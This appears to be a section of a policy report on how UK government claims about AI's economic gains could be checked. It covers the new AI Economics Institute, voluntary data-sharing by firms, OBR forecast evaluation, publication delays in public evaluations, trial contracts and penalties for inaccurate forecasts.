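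### The AI Economics Institute

On 8 June 2026 the British government announced its own research body. *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026) describes it as a joint organisation of the Treasury and DSIT, modelled on the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI systems for dangers. The new institute's chair, Simon Johnson, shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics with Daron Acemoglu, whose forecast was the lowest of those compared earlier.

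In its prospectus, the AI Economics Institute (2026) asks much the same questions a checker would: how firms adopt AI, how this affects productivity and through which channels, who receives the gains, and how pay, competition and trade change. It plans to run its own studies and to test the assumptions behind existing models. It acknowledges that evidence of effects on whole firms or the economy is "currently limited".

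However, the institute exists to inform policy. Neither founding document gives it the task of comparing ministers' past forecasts with results, and it will publish only "selected analysis". One of its two parent departments also produced the £45 billion figure. The institute appears to have published no research in its first six months, though that is a short time for a new body.

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft signed a joint statement with the government when the institute opened. They promised "close collaboration" and agreed to share insights about how people use AI, building on data they already publish. The government promised to set up a working group with them by the end of June. The statement doesn't list the data to be shared, set delivery dates or include a rule about publishing results. These omissions matter because the companies' logs record when each customer started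 using a tool and how heavily they used it. No official survey can match that detail, although each company sees only its own customers.

A further 37 organisations signed the UK government's *AI Adoption Insights agreement* (2026), under which they share aggregated, anonymised data that may cover what they use AI for, how they support staff and how they are redesigning work. According to a note, "Firms remain in control of what they choose to provide." The signatories include HSBC, BT and Rolls-Royce, but also Microsoft, Oracle, Salesforce and Amazon Web Services, which sell AI. They agreed to meet after six months to review progress, so the meeting is due in December 2026.

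### What volunteered averages can test

Firms could still usefully report how many of their staff use AI and how many hours they spend on training and reorganisation. An evaluator needs these figures to judge whether a missing gain is only delayed. Firms' answers would also help the ONS write better survey questions.

Pooled figures that firms choose to send can't show whether AI raised output. Firms that gained are more likely to report. If 20 firms gained 6 per cent and 20 gained nothing, the true average is 3 per cent. If 16 of the successful firms and six of the others report, the reported average is 4.4 per cent. Pooling also hides when each firm adopted AI. An average gain of 3 per cent could mean that every firm gained 3 per cent, or that firms that adopted in 2024 gained 6 per cent and an equal number of later adopters gained nothing.

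The institute could solve the dating problem without seeing any single firm's accounts. It could ask for quarterly totals of sales and paid hours, grouped by the year the firms adopted AI, with at least ten firms in each group. But firms would still decide whether to take part, and the institute would have no figures for firms without AI.

Tax records, linked to the ONS survey of AI use, would deal with both gaps, because firms can't choose to leave them blank. So far the institute has said only that it will work with the ONS and the tax authority, HMRC, to "explore" what they could make available. Statistics Denmark has already linked data on chatbot use with data on pay. *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account* describes a set of AI figures that the ONS is preparing within the national accounts. These could help to separate selling AI from using it.

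Economists at the US central bank have done some checking with existing data. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, conclude that AI's effect on national productivity appears small so far, and that the recent pickup probably has causes older than generative AI. They finished most of the analysis in June 2026 and write in their own names, so the paper doesn't commit anyone to repeating it.

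### Forecasters who publish their misses

By law, Britain's budget forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), must assess the accuracy of its past forecasts at least once a year. Its *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) compares the result for the 2024–25 financial year with forecasts made one, two and five years earlier. The government borrowed £152 billion that year, whereas the OBR had forecast £85 billion in March 2023 and £87 billion in March 2024. The OBR traces most of the gap to inflation and interest rates after the 2022 energy shock and to later spending decisions. It has since changed its assumption about how energy prices feed into other prices, and it publishes the spreadsheets.

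The OBR still chooses which of its forecasts to test. For the five-year comparison, it used a scenario from July 2020 instead of its official forecast from that March, which it made before anyone understood the scale of the pandemic. It explained this sensible choice. But an AI promoter with the same freedom could discard any forecast that an unexpected event had made inaccurate, so somebody else should pick the forecast before anyone knows the result.

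Ministers have no such duty for their own figures. In his October answer, recorded by UK Parliament, Narayan said that AI adoption and investment in data could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to productivity growth. The bottom of that range is twice the OBR's 0.2 points for AI, although the figures don't cover quite the same thing. The Commons science committee wants something closer to the OBR's routine. According to Beyond the Vote, it has called for the Government Digital Service to publish a framework for judging digital spending, and for departments to report their progress against it every year.

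Highways England, the country's road builder, evaluates its own schemes, but in 2019 its regulator, the ORR, hired outsiders to examine how well it does so. Hyperion Infrastructure Consultancy's *Reviewing Highways England's evaluation of its capital investment programme's benefits* (2020) praised the method and reported that the Department for Transport considered it "best in class". But since 2017, reports had been published an average of 27 months after they were finished. Of the 20 major schemes from the current programme that had been open for more than a year, the company had completed evaluations of six and published two. Part of the delay arose because the company had brought the work in-house from an external consultant in 2017 to build its own expertise.

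After a wait like that, an AI study would describe software that suppliers had long since replaced.

### Who controls the study

| Arrangement | What it protects against | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's own study | Missing data, since the supplier can see how customers use the tool | The supplier chooses the customers, the measure and whether to publish |
| Firm with an academic partner | Weak methods, since the researchers' reputations depend on the work | The firm can end the trial early or withhold data, and firms that expect bad news may not take part |
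| Public evaluator | Commercial pressure | The department may have promoted the tool, and ministers choose which number to announce |
| Registered protocol with guaranteed publication | Changing the measure after seeing the results, and burying bad ones | A poor design stays poor, and somebody has to enforce the publication date |

Britain's two Copilot evaluations show the limits of public control. The Department for Business and Trade published that it had found no robust evidence of higher productivity, but ministers announced the other team's figure of 26 minutes. An outside partner can help. For the UK Statistics Authority's *National Statistician's Independent Review of the Measurement of Public Services Productivity*, officials commissioned research with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, to develop a way of measuring gains from generative AI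 in the Department for Transport.

Researchers register a trial by publicly filing its design and main measure before they see any results. Outsiders can then count how many trials began and how many have reported results. In the example of the 20 trials, a reader would see that 18 results were missing and distrust the other two. Registration doesn't oblige anyone to publish, so the contract has to require it. The contract could give the firm 30 days to remove trade secrets from a draft, with no right to block the findings, and let the evaluator publish after a fixed date.

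Firms can fairly object that their data is confidential, since output per worker is useful to rivals. But evaluators only need to publish the size of the effect, the method and the uncertainty. They can analyse the records inside a secure system, as researchers do with tax data. Secrecy is harder to justify when a company wants the public to rely on the result. METR's assessment of Anthropic, for example, is hard to use because of its redactions.

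### What should follow a missed forecast

A promoter should at least correct the figure. Bot Mutiny's *UK Government's £400 Billion AI Boost Figure Came From a Google-Commissioned Report* (2026), a summary of a WIRED magazine investigation, says that ministers had the lower estimate from at least November 2025, while departments and agencies kept using the £400 billion figure. A department that revises a forecast should also replace the old number wherever the government still publishes it.

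Correcting a claim about benefits may not change the spending, because a break clause gives a department little power unless it has a replacement ready. The Week in Data's *Clause and effect* reports that NHS England withdrew a claim that 137 NHS trusts were benefiting from a data platform supplied by the American company Palantir, after it emerged that 29 were using it rarely or not at all. The £330 million contract had a clause that would have let ministers end it in 2027, but they kept the company on until 2029, saying they needed two more years to find British suppliers.

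Departments can avoid some of this by approving AI in stages, with a controlled trial before the full rollout, as Frontier Economics' *Assessing the returns from investing in AI* suggests. For example, a tool for 10,000 staff might cost £4 million a year and bring annual benefits of £6 million if it works and £1 million if it doesn't. The department can sign a two-year contract for everyone, or try the tool on 1,000 people for a year and then decide. The table shows the expected net benefit of each option over the two years, assuming the trial correctly shows whether the tool works.

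| Chance that the tool works | Buy for everyone now | Trial first |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −£1.0 million | £0.95 million |
| 76% | £1.6 million | £1.6 million |
| 90% | £3.0 million | £1.95 million |

Delay is therefore a good objection when a department is already fairly sure that the tool works. If the department is less than about 76 per cent sure, waiting is the better choice. The evidence on office assistants so far would not justify 76 per cent confidence in a new one.

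Payment by results puts some of the risk on the supplier, which will probably raise its price to cover it. A single target makes a poor contract, because even if a tool delivers exactly the 4 per cent gain its supplier promised, the measured gain will fall below 4 per cent about half the time by chance. A bonus that rises steadily, from nothing at 2 per cent to the full amount at 6, would be fairer. The supplier shouldn't collect the data that determine its payment.

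Flyvbjerg and Bester want to go further and reward forecasters for accuracy and penalise them for misses. The form of the penalty matters. Suppose a consultant thinks gains of 0 and 6 per cent are equally likely, and will be fined £1,000 times the square of her miss in percentage points. If she forecasts 3 per cent, she pays £9,000 either way. If she forecasts 6, she pays either nothing or £36,000, an average of £18,000. Her expected fine is lowest if she forecasts her honest average of 3 per cent, but she would still gain by forecasting 6 if that won her client a contract and brought her more than the extra £9,000.

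Penalties could also punish honest forecasters, because forecasts for chosen projects tend to be too high even when the forecasters are unbiased. A department should therefore judge a supplier on many contracts and expect some shortfall. National forecasts are easier to score fairly because everyone is predicting the same economy, so an evaluator can compare the economist whom ministers quoted with the cautious ones they ignored. Forecasters might respond by leaving out dates or adding untestable conditions. A government could discourage this by declining to cite any forecast without a date, a measure and a range.

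A full evaluation of every chatbot licence would waste money. Highways England evaluated every scheme costing more than £10 million and only a sample of the smaller ones. Departments could use the same rule for AI, provided someone other than the supplier or the team that bought the tool draws the sample.
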